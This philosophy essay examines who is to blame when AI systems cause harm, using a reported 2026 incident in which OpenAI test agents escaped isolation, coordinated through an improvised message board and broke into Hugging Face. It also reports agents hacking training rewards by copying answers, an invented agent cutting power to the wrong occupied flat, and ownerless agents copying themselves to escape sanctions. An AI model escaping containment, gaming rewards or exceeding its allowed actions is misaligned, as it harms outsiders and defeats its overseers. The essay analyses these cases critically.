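Most theories of blame require that a person had enough control over what happened, and either knew what might happen or was at fault for not knowing. A driver lacks control when well-maintained brakes suddenly fail, and a host who serves nuts to a guest with a secret allergy doesn't know the danger. But if the guest had mentioned the allergy in a letter that the host never bothered to open, the host would be at fault for not knowing. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance.

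People can deserve blame for a harm without having bad intentions. When OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If he is right, malice is not a ground for blame in this case. But people can also deserve blame for recklessness, which is knowingly taking a risk without a good enough reason, and for carelessness, which is failing to notice a risk they should have noticed.

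### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine both conditions. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. A candle needs no written manual because everyone knows what candles do. Someone who uses a candle properly and still burns down their house is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

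Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. The programmers didn't write the rule it was following, and they couldn't have found it by inspecting the neural network's weights. The building's managers didn't choose the lift's behaviour either.

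The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened, and knew or should have known what might happen.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its users cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
5. So when a learning machine does unexpected harm, there may be nobody to blame.

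Matthias takes step 4 for granted. He also thinks society can't avoid the problem by giving up learning machines, because simpler machines can't do tasks such as medical diagnosis.

### Testing the premises on the Hugging Face incident

Matthias's version of premise 1 is stricter than the one above. He requires a responsible person to know "the particular facts" surrounding their action, and doesn't mention facts they should have known. Read literally, this would excuse a surgeon who never looked at the patient's notes. The premise is plausible only if it allows for culpable ignorance, which makes the rest of the argument harder to complete.

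Premise 2 is true of the attack's details. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI says that the AI agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software Artifactory. But the company controlled whether the test ran and under what conditions. It had intentionally left off the safeguards it uses for released models. On 27 June, 12 days before the break-in began, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Because they could have stopped the test, they had some control over what the agents did next, even if they couldn't predict each step.

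OpenAI may also have encouraged the behaviour by accident. Axios reports that in one training run, AI agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got credit for finishing the task. Matthias's view that a learning machine's errors must be attributed to the machine and not to its designer is hard to accept when the designer's scoring rewarded the behaviour.

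Premise 3 adds little here, because OpenAI was also the user. Matthias is right that people can't supervise every action of a fast machine, and the AI agents took 17,600 actions over about five days, or two or three a minute. But an automated alarm and a person willing to act on it would have been enough, without anyone approving each action. The premise is more convincing for a rural clinic that buys a diagnosis system because it has no specialist to check the results.

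A few philosophers reject premise 4. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues that some AI systems can be blameworthy in a limited sense, because their behaviour can show what they care about. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Christian List thinks some AI systems could bear a form of responsibility, as organised groups do.

Even if they are right, blaming the AI system would achieve little. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) reviews what philosophers think blame is for, including discouraging bad behaviour, making people more sensitive to moral reasons and getting wrongdoers to feel remorse. A developer can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, without blaming it, and a model's apology is poor evidence of remorse. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype involved in the attack as a precaution, and few people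 would call that a punishment.

Blaming the machine may also let people off too easily. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* tested reactions to a story in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the people involved.

Matthias's argument therefore doesn't show that nobody was to blame in July 2026. It applies better to a developer who took every reasonable precaution, had no warning and still caused harm.

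### Blame for taking the risk

Many people would reply to Matthias that whoever releases a system they know to be unpredictable is to blame for taking that risk. He partly accepts this in a footnote, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". In another footnote he says statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors.

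Statistics do help, however, in judging whether someone was right to take a risk. A van driver may know that one trip in 50 on bald tyres ends in a crash. The driver can't predict which trip it will be, but the figure is a very good reason to blame them for setting out.

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) develops this reply by treating the use of such a system as delegation. People who delegate a task remain responsible for the result, even if they no longer control the system or know what it is doing when the harm occurs. Porter includes both those who design and approve the system and those who use it.

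People can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. Porter thinks the people who delegated are to blame if they were negligent, if they weighed the risk without considering moral values, or if the system's purpose does not justify the danger. OpenAI had a serious purpose, since developers need to know how well their models can attack software. On this account, most of the criticism should concern how the company ran the test rather than its decision to run one.

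Porter's account narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the purpose was good and everyone took proper care, the people who delegated are responsible but not to blame. In other cases, someone may be to blame, but less than the harm seems to warrant. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much the leading theories can assign.

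Suppose an engineer skips a routine check, expecting an hour of lost service at worst, and an AI agent then disables a hospital's computers and three patients die. The engineer deserves blame for skipping the check, but it is much less clear that they deserve blame for three deaths. Under Da Silva's definition, the difference would be a gap if people have good reason to want more blame. People may have no such reason, and may expect a serious fault because the harm was serious.

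### Is it enough to know that something will go wrong?

In a 1983 paper, the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. The doctor doesn't know the treatment is dangerous, but would have known if they had read the latest medical journals. Any blame for the treatment therefore seems to depend on the earlier failure to read them.

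A developer facing an open-ended risk may have no published warning of the specific harm. Even after studying every published incident, it may know only that its new system will probably surprise it in some way. If that general knowledge were enough for blame, nearly every inventor would be to blame for nearly everything that followed from their invention, since even the first printers could have expected surprises. But if it were never enough, a developer could avoid blame by deliberately not learning about specific risks.

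Whether someone is to blame for an unforeseen harm seems to depend on what they could have done with the general knowledge they had. A chemist who mixes two untested compounds may have no idea what gas they will give off, but can still work under a fume hood, which protects against many different gases. Anyone who mixes them in a crowded kitchen is to blame if the gas turns out to be poisonous, even if they didn't know which gas to expect.

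In one of Porter's cases, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and adapt their pressure to each person's preferences. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter suggests that arguably nobody was negligent in failing to foresee this harm. Nobody could have been expected to think of the lawnmower, but a fixed limit on how hard the robot can pull would have protected Tom from this cause and many others. If the designers could easily have added one, they had no good excuse for leaving it out.

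The same applies to isolating and monitoring a test of AI agents. OpenAI had tried to isolate its test, and an unknown software flaw is a fair excuse for the first failure. The excuse is weaker for what happened after staff saw AI agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has admitted that it could have responded earlier, but hindsight can make a warning look clearer than it was. It is fairer to judge OpenAI by what a careful person would have concluded on 27 June, when alarms of this kind may have been common and mostly harmless.

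Some harms would happen despite every general precaution. Suppose a company monitors its chatbot for every known problem and responds to every complaint, but after ten years researchers find that the chatbot's patience has made its users less tolerant of other people. The company knew there might be some slow social effect, but it could not tell from that which precaution to take. Its only choice was whether to launch the chatbot, and if launching was reasonable given everything it knew, nobody seems to be to blame. Matthias's conclusion looks right in cases like this.

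Another philosopher, Gideon Rosen, would excuse far more people. He argued in 2004 that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier wrong that the person knowingly committed. His view would excuse the staff on call in June if they sincerely believed they had looked into the alarm properly. It would also excuse anyone whose mistakes had led the staff to believe this. Very few people would be to blame for anything under this standard. Most people reject it in daily life, where they blame a friend who simply forgot to pick them up from the airport.

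Each unforeseen harm also makes similar harms harder to excuse later. After the incidents of 2026, a developer whose AI agents attack an outsider in 2027 can't say that nobody had thought of it, so the same carelessness would deserve more blame than before.

### Two careless developers

Suppose two developers run the same badly monitored test. At one, AI agents break into a hospital and patients die. At the other, the agents happen to find nothing worth attacking. The staff at both were equally careless and had the same control and knowledge, yet nearly everyone would blame the first developer more.

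The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in 1976. Nagel compared two careless drivers, only one of whom has a child run into the road. If people are to blame only for what they control, the drivers are equally to blame, since neither controlled the child. But if results also affect blame, people can deserve more of it through bad luck, which conflicts with the idea that blame depends only on what they control.

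Michael Zimmerman distinguishes how much someone is to blame from how many things they are to blame for. On his view, both developers are equally blameworthy, but one is also to blame for deaths. This seems right but incomplete. People often discover carelessness through its bad results, so they are angrier at the unlucky developer partly because they have more evidence that this developer was careless.

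Blaming only the unlucky developers gives the others little reason to change. Suppose 100 developers each run a test with a 5% chance of hurting an outsider. About five will hurt someone, and if critics notice only those five, the other 95 may even conclude that their precautions worked. To blame all 100 fairly, people would need to know how each one ran its test.

On a more radical view, moral responsibility depends only on what goes on inside a person, not on results. What an AI system does is at most a result of somebody's decision, so nobody is responsible for it. The responsibility gap is then real but harmless, because people remain fully responsible for their decisions, and a careless developer is as blameworthy as before. The view is consistent and treats the two developers equally. But it also implies that a murderer is responsible only for trying to cause the victim's death, not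 for the death itself, and few people will accept that merely to solve a problem about AI.

### Would a gap do any harm?

Philosophers still disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. The outline of FAU's April 2026 workshop, *Beyond Responsibility*, calls both their definition and their existence contested. Several sceptics argue that such gaps are either old or nothing to worry about.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that people have always lived with harms that are nobody's fault, such as when a bridge collapses although everyone took reasonable care. They would accept the same for AI, provided that it reduces overall risk, that each person's own risk is as small as possible, and that systems fail as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some responsibility gaps are acceptable,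 but reply that this argument assumes what is in dispute. Nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, whereas engineers know what it means for a bridge.

Storms are nobody's fault either, but people don't usually feel that somebody must answer for one. Da Silva reports Johannes Himmelreich's explanation of the difference, which is that a responsibility gap exists only if something with at least minimal agency did the harm, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. The July attack meets the first condition, and it meets the third because a person who broke into Hugging Face would plainly be responsible. The dispute is over whether anybody is responsible for the attack.

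Daniel Tigard denies that responsibility gaps can exist. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that there is no gap if people can trace the harm to a responsible human, and that if they can't, their demand to blame somebody is mistaken. Even if he is right, it may be hard to find out who was at fault, or so many people may share the blame that nobody acts on it.

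In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs challenges pessimists about responsibility gaps to say exactly when the gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity nobody minds. Champagne's reply is mostly about words, because if Königs is right about the facts, people could simply stop using the word "gap".

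A better answer to Königs is to name what is lost when nobody can be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation. These are real losses, but laws could address both without settling who deserves blame.

In 2016, John Danaher described a further problem, which he called the retribution gap. When something terrible happens, many people want somebody punished and expect the law to do it. If a machine caused the harm and no person deserves punishment, the law can't fairly meet that expectation. People may then lose trust in the law or pick a scapegoat, such as the junior employee who pressed the button.

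One of several replies Gogoshin describes is that people should resist the desire for retribution because it is suspect. Königs suggests that penalties with a forward-looking purpose, such as deterring future harm, can also satisfy the public's desire for justice. That may often work, since a large fine can look like punishment whatever the official reason for it. But if the company did nothing wrong, the public is satisfied only because it misunderstands the fine, and the company has become a scapegoat.

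Danaher later argued that some gaps in responsibility are welcome. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Whoever chooses may feel guilty for years, even if they chose well. Letting a machine decide could spare the staff that guilt. The argument applies only where every option is bad and someone has to choose, so it would not excuse a developer that could have monitored its test.

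Part of the disagreement is older than AI. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace it to whether being responsible comes before being held responsible, or the other way round. On the first view, responsibility is a fact about someone's control and knowledge, so unpredictable machines can leave a "responsibility gap", where nobody meets the standard. On the second, it rests on how people reasonably respond to one another, and they can adjust their practices as machines change. Oimann and Tollon found no one who holds the second view and also believes in a gap. The second view has limits, though, since children would not become blameworthy just because most adults started blaming them.

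### Four things that can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps and say that some can arise without machines that learn.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
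| Moral accountability | People able to explain their actions to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient why a system reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain decisions to citizens | Private contractors can't or won't explain errors in a US state's welfare software |
| Active responsibility | People who see, and can carry out, their duty to prevent harm | A manager sincerely believes that a product's effects on privacy are not their concern |

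Unlike the others, the last gap exists before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that knowing one's duty may not be enough. Soldiers who know the laws of war may still misuse a new AI weapon because they lack the training to use it or the confidence to resist a superior.

Da Silva objects that putting all four under one name causes confusion. A system that explains itself perfectly might improve public accountability and still leave nobody to blame for a death. That is true, but the list is useful in practice mainly because it separates the four. When nobody deserves blame, a victim may still be able to get an explanation, and a developer can still do more to prevent the next harm.

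### Answering and repairing without blame

Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander, and people would think less of him if he shrugged and said that he had driven carefully. He is not to blame, yet he seems to owe the parents something. Tannenbaum argues more generally, in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, that a person can be morally responsible for harming someone even if the action was neither wrong nor blameworthy.

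The driver may owe an honest account of what happened, an expression of regret and help for the family. Giving an account requires knowing what happened, but not admitting fault. Helping the family doesn't require fault either, and here luck rightly makes a difference, because only the unlucky driver has a victim to help. Apology is harder because some apologies admit fault. The driver can say "I'm sorry that this happened to you" without accepting blame, but "I'm sorry for what I did wrong" would be false if the driver did nothing wrong.

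OpenAI's response in July included some of these things before anyone had decided how far it was to blame. It notified the maker of the flawed software, helped Hugging Face investigate and gave the company's security team access to its models. It was slower to explain what had happened. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026). The full technical report followed on 26 August. A few weeks is a reasonable time for a complicated investigation, but the people affected still needed to hear early what the company knew and when it would tell them the rest.

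*After Harm* argues that those responsible for an algorithm must try to repair the moral damage it does. If they don't, people may gradually lose trust in the system, its provider and the authorities that regulate it. *Find the Gap* also recommends looking forward, by making the people behind AI systems more answerable to those they affect. Both recommendations are sensible, but blame is still needed when someone deserves it. If a company could settle every careless harm with an explanation and a repair, it might come to treat both as ordinary business costs.

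It is also hard to say why a blameless developer owes these things. *Pitfalls of Being in the World* (Mason, 2023) builds on Joseph Raz's idea that people are responsible for some things they do by accident, because they see themselves as having "a domain of secure competence". An experienced waiter who drops a tray, for example, sees the accident as his own doing. The idea is hard to apply to AI, since developers often can't predict what a new model will do and so have no secure competence there. But a company that sells its model as dependable has publicly claimed that competence, and can't easily disown the model's failures.

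Elsewhere, Mason argues that people can take on responsibility for things they did not fully control. According to Gogoshin, Mason doesn't think they have a moral duty to do so. They do it because they value a relationship, and they can do it only for actions that are genuinely their own. A person who hurts a friend by accident has such a reason, but a developer may have no relationship with the stranger its AI agent harms, and may say that the action was not its own. Porter's idea of delegation gives a firmer basis for responsibility to strangers, because the developer chose to have a machine act on its behalf and would have kept the benefits if all had gone well.

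## How is responsibility divided when many people and machines contributed?

Porter's idea of delegation is easiest to apply when one organisation develops, deploys and uses a system, as OpenAI did in July 2026. When these roles are split among several actors, responsibility can be hard to assign even if every part works as its maker intended, so the difficulty is not limited to the unpredictable machines that worried Matthias.

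### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. People often respond by blaming whoever is in charge, or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. A minister may have had no way of knowing about a clerk's mistake, and blaming a whole department treats the person who objected to a bad plan the same as the person who ignored the objection. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they caused and what they chose.

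In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) explains her view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. When there are many contributors, it is hard to trace who caused the harm. Software companies also tend to treat bugs as inevitable, so nobody asks whether a particular bug was somebody's fault. People blame the computer, and companies use their terms of service to keep ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

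Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies these ideas to a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. The manufacturer had replaced the physical safety devices of earlier models with software, which contained errors that those devices would have caught. The machine often stopped with cryptic error messages, so hospital staff got used to pressing a key to continue. Any one of these contributions might have done no harm without the others.

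Responsibility is often easier to assign when the outcome is described more specifically, as Thompson (2014) suggests in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. Even if no one can name the person who caused an oil spill, it may be quite easy to name those who skipped the usual safety checks on the well. Managers also cannot always plead ignorance, because some kinds of mistake are so common that any competent manager should expect them. Thompson accepts, however, that even after investigators have blamed everyone fairly, the harm may be far greater than anything those people did.

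### An invented case

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to look after a block of flats. An employee tells it to switch off the electricity in Flat 12, which is empty. The switch for Flat 12 is offline, so the AI agent looks for another way to do the job and switches off the electricity in Flat 12A instead. The owner of Flat 12A, who lives there and has never dealt with the agency, depends on an electric oxygen machine and spends a week in hospital as a result.

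| Actor | Its step | What it knew | What would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model to keep trying when something fails, as customers wanted | The model sometimes accepts a near match | Training it to ask before risky actions |
| Software company | Built the AI agent on the model and tested 500 switch-offs without an error | Customers could turn off human approval | Making approval compulsory for cutting power |
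| Toolmaker | Made a remote switching tool that offers the "closest match", because people mistype addresses | Some matches are wrong | Refusing to switch anything without an exact match |
| Deployer (the agency) | Turned off approval after staff had approved 2,000 requests without finding a mistake | The block had flats with similar numbers | Keeping approval for cutting power |
| User (the employee) | Gave a clear and correct instruction | Flat 12 was empty | Checking afterwards which flat had lost power |

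Every step is defensible, and any of the five could have prevented the harm. But the danger came from a combination of three facts. The toolmaker knew that the tool offered near matches, the developer knew that the model accepted them and the agency knew that nobody was checking, though none of them knew all three. The software company's tests were also weaker than they looked. If one switch-off in 1,000 went wrong, 500 tests would find no error about 61% of the time.

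Some of the five excuses are better than others. Anyone could have seen that cutting off the wrong home could be dangerous, even without foreseeing an oxygen machine, and compulsory approval would have guarded against many different mistakes. The software company and the agency therefore seem most at fault. The employee has the best excuse, because they had no reason to think that the AI agent would choose another flat.

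### Three failures that look alike

After an accident like this, each company can blame another, and the public may conclude, sometimes correctly, that nobody is responsible. If the agency had required approval, and the employee had approved a request that showed the right address because of a database error nobody could have discovered, everyone would have taken proper care. The neighbour would still need help and compensation, but looking for a culprit would be a mistake.

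In a different version of the case, all five actors notice wrong matches months earlier and assume that somebody else will deal with them. All five are at fault, although their excuses sound the same as those of people who took proper care. Adding people can make it less likely that anyone acts. Someone who knows that nobody else will report a problem might report it 95% of the time. If five people each expect the others to report it, and so each does so only 20% of the time, there is a 33% chance that nobody will.

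People can also blame the wrong person. The agency might dismiss the employee, who gave the instruction and whose name is on the request. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied how this happens in accidents involving automated systems. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Naughton's column *Moral crumple zones* lists some of Elish's cases, including the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

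In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some of the blame, because investigators found that the driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. But a person in a moral crumple zone, who takes the blame for a system's failures, can be partly at fault and still be held far too responsible.

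Formally putting a human in charge is therefore poor evidence that the human has control. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the operators had confusing displays, too little training and only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. Buddeberg (2026) argues in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that human overseers can take responsibility for an AI system's decisions only if they understand how the system works and why it proposes each decision, can weigh the moral and legal issues, and have enough time for a proper review. Buddeberg doubts that organisations can always find such people. If they can't, naming someone as responsible for the decision mainly provides a person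 to blame.

### Is there too much responsibility?

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Responsibility here means answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed. People are answerable if they contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, is answerable, and so are most of the people who build, test, sell and use an AI system that hurts someone.

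In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, rather than half, because each partly caused all of it. Adding a third contributor would not reduce either's responsibility.

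Kiener thinks that when many parties are responsible, it is impractical to hold them all answerable and unjust to single out a few. One solution is for one of them to volunteer. If the software company declares that it will answer for the accident, the neighbour can hold it to that without treating it unfairly.

Both sides of the dilemma seem weaker than Kiener suggests. A regulator could easily ask five organisations for a written explanation, even though questioning thousands of engineers would be hard. Singling someone out is also not arbitrary if there is a good reason to choose them, such as that they could most easily have prevented the harm.

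On Kiener's view, the neighbour has a right to an explanation, and none of the five can refuse to give one on the grounds that others contributed too. The view does not settle who was at fault or who should pay. It works less well for open-ended risks, because it applies only if the actors had a duty to guard against the type of harm that occurred. The toolmaker plainly had a duty to avoid switching off the wrong flat. If an AI system causes a kind of harm that nobody has thought of, it may be unclear whether anyone had a duty to guard against it.

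### The Accountability Horizon

An April 2026 paper goes further and presents a mathematical proof that some groups of people and AI agents can't divide responsibility acceptably. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, start with four conditions that any fair division should meet:

- Only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
- Nobody's share of responsibility exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
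- At least one participant's share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For example, one model diagnoses a patient, another recommends a treatment, and a doctor reviews the recommendation and sends corrections back to the first model. Each AI agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying how much it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how much of its reasoning the supervisor can't work out. If the lowest score in the loop is above 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of participants in the smallest such loop, no division of responsibility can meet all four conditions.

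In their proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the participants in the loop, so only they can bear responsibility for them. Because the AI agents are partly unpredictable, no participant can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 minus the autonomy score, which also limits each participant's share of the responsibility. If these limits add up to less than 100%, the participants can't together bear all of the responsibility.

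| Participants in the loop | Autonomy score | Largest share each can bear | Sum of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 40% | 120% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 30% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 30% | 300% |

With three participants and a score of 0.7, at least 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that audits and oversight boards can't remove this shortfall unless they also make the AI agents less autonomous.

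The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would want and its own choices. The pattern of who influences whom must stay fixed, and the loop must settle into a single stable state. Finally, participants must have some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if they have some effect on it.

### Does the theorem fit real organisations?

The addition is correct, but the limit on each share is hard to accept. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. The shooter could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the second condition limits their share of the responsibility to about 17%. Nobody else was involved, so the other 83% belongs to nobody. The example involves no AI or feedback loop, which suggests that the impossibility comes largely from treating a probability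 as a share of blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that a fair division exists below the threshold avoids such cases by assuming that the participants' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%, which is usually false for a rare accident.

An AI agent can act unpredictably and still produce predictable results. Everyone may be able to see that a reckless trading program will lose money, even if nobody knows which shares it will buy.

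Another problem is that the people with the most control are often outside the loop. At the letting agency, a manager who never exchanges a message with the AI agent can still decide whether its actions need approval. The assumption that patterns of influence stay fixed is also doubtful. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents improvised a message board and began to influence one another in ways nobody had planned.

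The theorem overstates how often responsibility can be divided fairly, because it lets AI agents bear shares of it. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's medical example, the loop contains two models and one doctor. The score of 0.175 is below the threshold of 0.667, so a fair division exists according to the theorem. But if software can't bear responsibility, only the doctor can, and the doctor's share can't exceed 82.5%, which leaves at least 17.5% unassigned. The theorem also implies, contrary to the problem of many hands, that large loops are easier to govern than small ones, since ten participants with a limit of 30% each can easily cover the total.

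Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their result on 3,000 simulated groups but acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent. They have not measured autonomy in any real organisation. Of their three worked examples, the medical and financial groups fall below the threshold, and a group of elected officials using AI has no loop. They got an impossible case only by raising the autonomy of the financial group's AI agents.

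They also show that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can be assigned to a group whose members caused the outcome together. Courts already do something similar when they hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. The theorem is still a useful warning to any organisation that plans to divide responsibility according to what each person could foresee, since some responsibility may be assigned to no one.

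### Naming a person and keeping records

Thompson proposes deciding in advance who will be responsible for what. After a failure, investigators should separate individual mistakes from faults in how the organisation works. The organisation should then appoint overseers to watch for such faults and correct them. If the overseers neglect this, it is clear who is to blame. Thompson admits it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by involving more people.

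Responsibility can be divided only if investigators are willing to name people. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals and instead criticised a general "failure of imagination". One of its leaders later said that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson objects that nobody could tell from its report which jobs needed to change. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which had more independent experts, traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes.

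One manager at the letting agency could be responsible for deciding what the AI agent may do without approval. This would help if the manager could restrict the agent and had time to review what it did. A manager without that power would be another crumple zone, blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. The manager also couldn't fix the toolmaker's search or the developer's training, so those companies would each need a responsible person too.

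Records help to show what happened. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) traces each decision from the model to the AI agent, its tools and the user. Burgess's main rule is that whoever receives an output is responsible for accepting it. A model may recommend switching off Flat 12A, but the AI agent doesn't have to do it, so the agent's owner is responsible for what the agent does. Burgess gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain. This approach is sensible for reading a log, but it assigns blame poorly because users often know least about the system, as with the agency employee who never saw the words "closest match".

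Even a complete record shows who did what but not who should have acted differently, and it is useless to a victim who can't see it. Cooper and colleagues argue that transparency is necessary for accountability but not enough. Someone must also have a duty to explain the record, and someone else must have the right to question them and judge the answer. In the invented case, the record is spread across at least four companies, and the neighbour has no contract with any of them.

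### Holding the organisation responsible

A simpler remedy is to hold the organisation responsible. It usually has more money than its staff and more power to change how it works, and nobody has to decide which employee was at fault. Thompson supports legal and financial penalties for organisations but objects to relying on them alone. If only the organisation is responsible, its members are all blamed or all excused, so careful and careless engineers are treated alike and have little personal reason to be careful. A fine can also fall on shareholders and junior staff who had no part in the decision.

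This remedy solves the problem of many hands within a company but not between companies. The neighbour would still face four organisations blaming one another. The EU AI Act's separate roles help only partly, because they can leave out the toolmaker. The companies could agree in advance which of them will answer to outsiders and then settle the rest among themselves. Such contracts would spare the victim a long search, but companies have little reason to sign them unless the law or an insurer requires them to.

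### AI agents without an owner

Sometimes there may be no organisation to hold responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They argue that requiring every AI agent to have a human sponsor would not be enough, because a sponsor can die, disappear or hide behind anonymous companies.

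One proposal is to make some AI agents legal persons, as companies are, without deciding whether the agents are conscious. It is modelled on maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because the owner may be far away or impossible to identify. Similarly, an AI agent that does business might have to register and keep money or insurance to cover possible damage. A court could take the money, or cancel the registration so that other businesses would refuse to deal with the agent.

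The comparison fails in an important way because a ship can't copy itself. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an AI agent under sanctions might copy itself and register under a new identity. They suggest keeping permanent records of which AI agent created which, so that copies inherit a bad reputation. This would work only if most businesses checked the register. An AI agent running on its own hardware could keep trading with those that didn't.

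Companies might also abuse legal personhood for AI agents to limit their own liability. Leibo and colleagues draw on Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund for a slave's business and risk losing only that fund. If a company could do the same with £10,000 and its AI agent then did £1 million of damage, the victims would bear £990,000 of the loss. Legal personhood therefore seems acceptable only as a last resort when nobody can find an owner, and it should never limit what a known owner has to pay. Even an agent with no owner usually has someone supplying its computing power, and it may be simpler to require that supplier to cut it off.

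### A shared and continuing duty

These remedies mostly concern what happens after a harm. Buddeberg argues that people also share a continuing duty to look for problems with AI, discuss them and make sure somebody deals with them. The idea comes partly from the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that this shared responsibility exists before anyone assigns particular tasks. It includes making sure those tasks get assigned and questioning the rules when circumstances change.

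Buddeberg also draws on the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote about clothes made in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt takes part in the system that makes the factory owner's wrong profitable, but has not committed that wrong. Young thought that everyone involved, including the victims, shares a duty to change such a system, and that what each person must do depends on their position and power. Buddeberg applies this to the poorly paid workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label data for AI companies. Those companies and their customers have duties to these workers even if no single customer's choice makes a noticeable difference.

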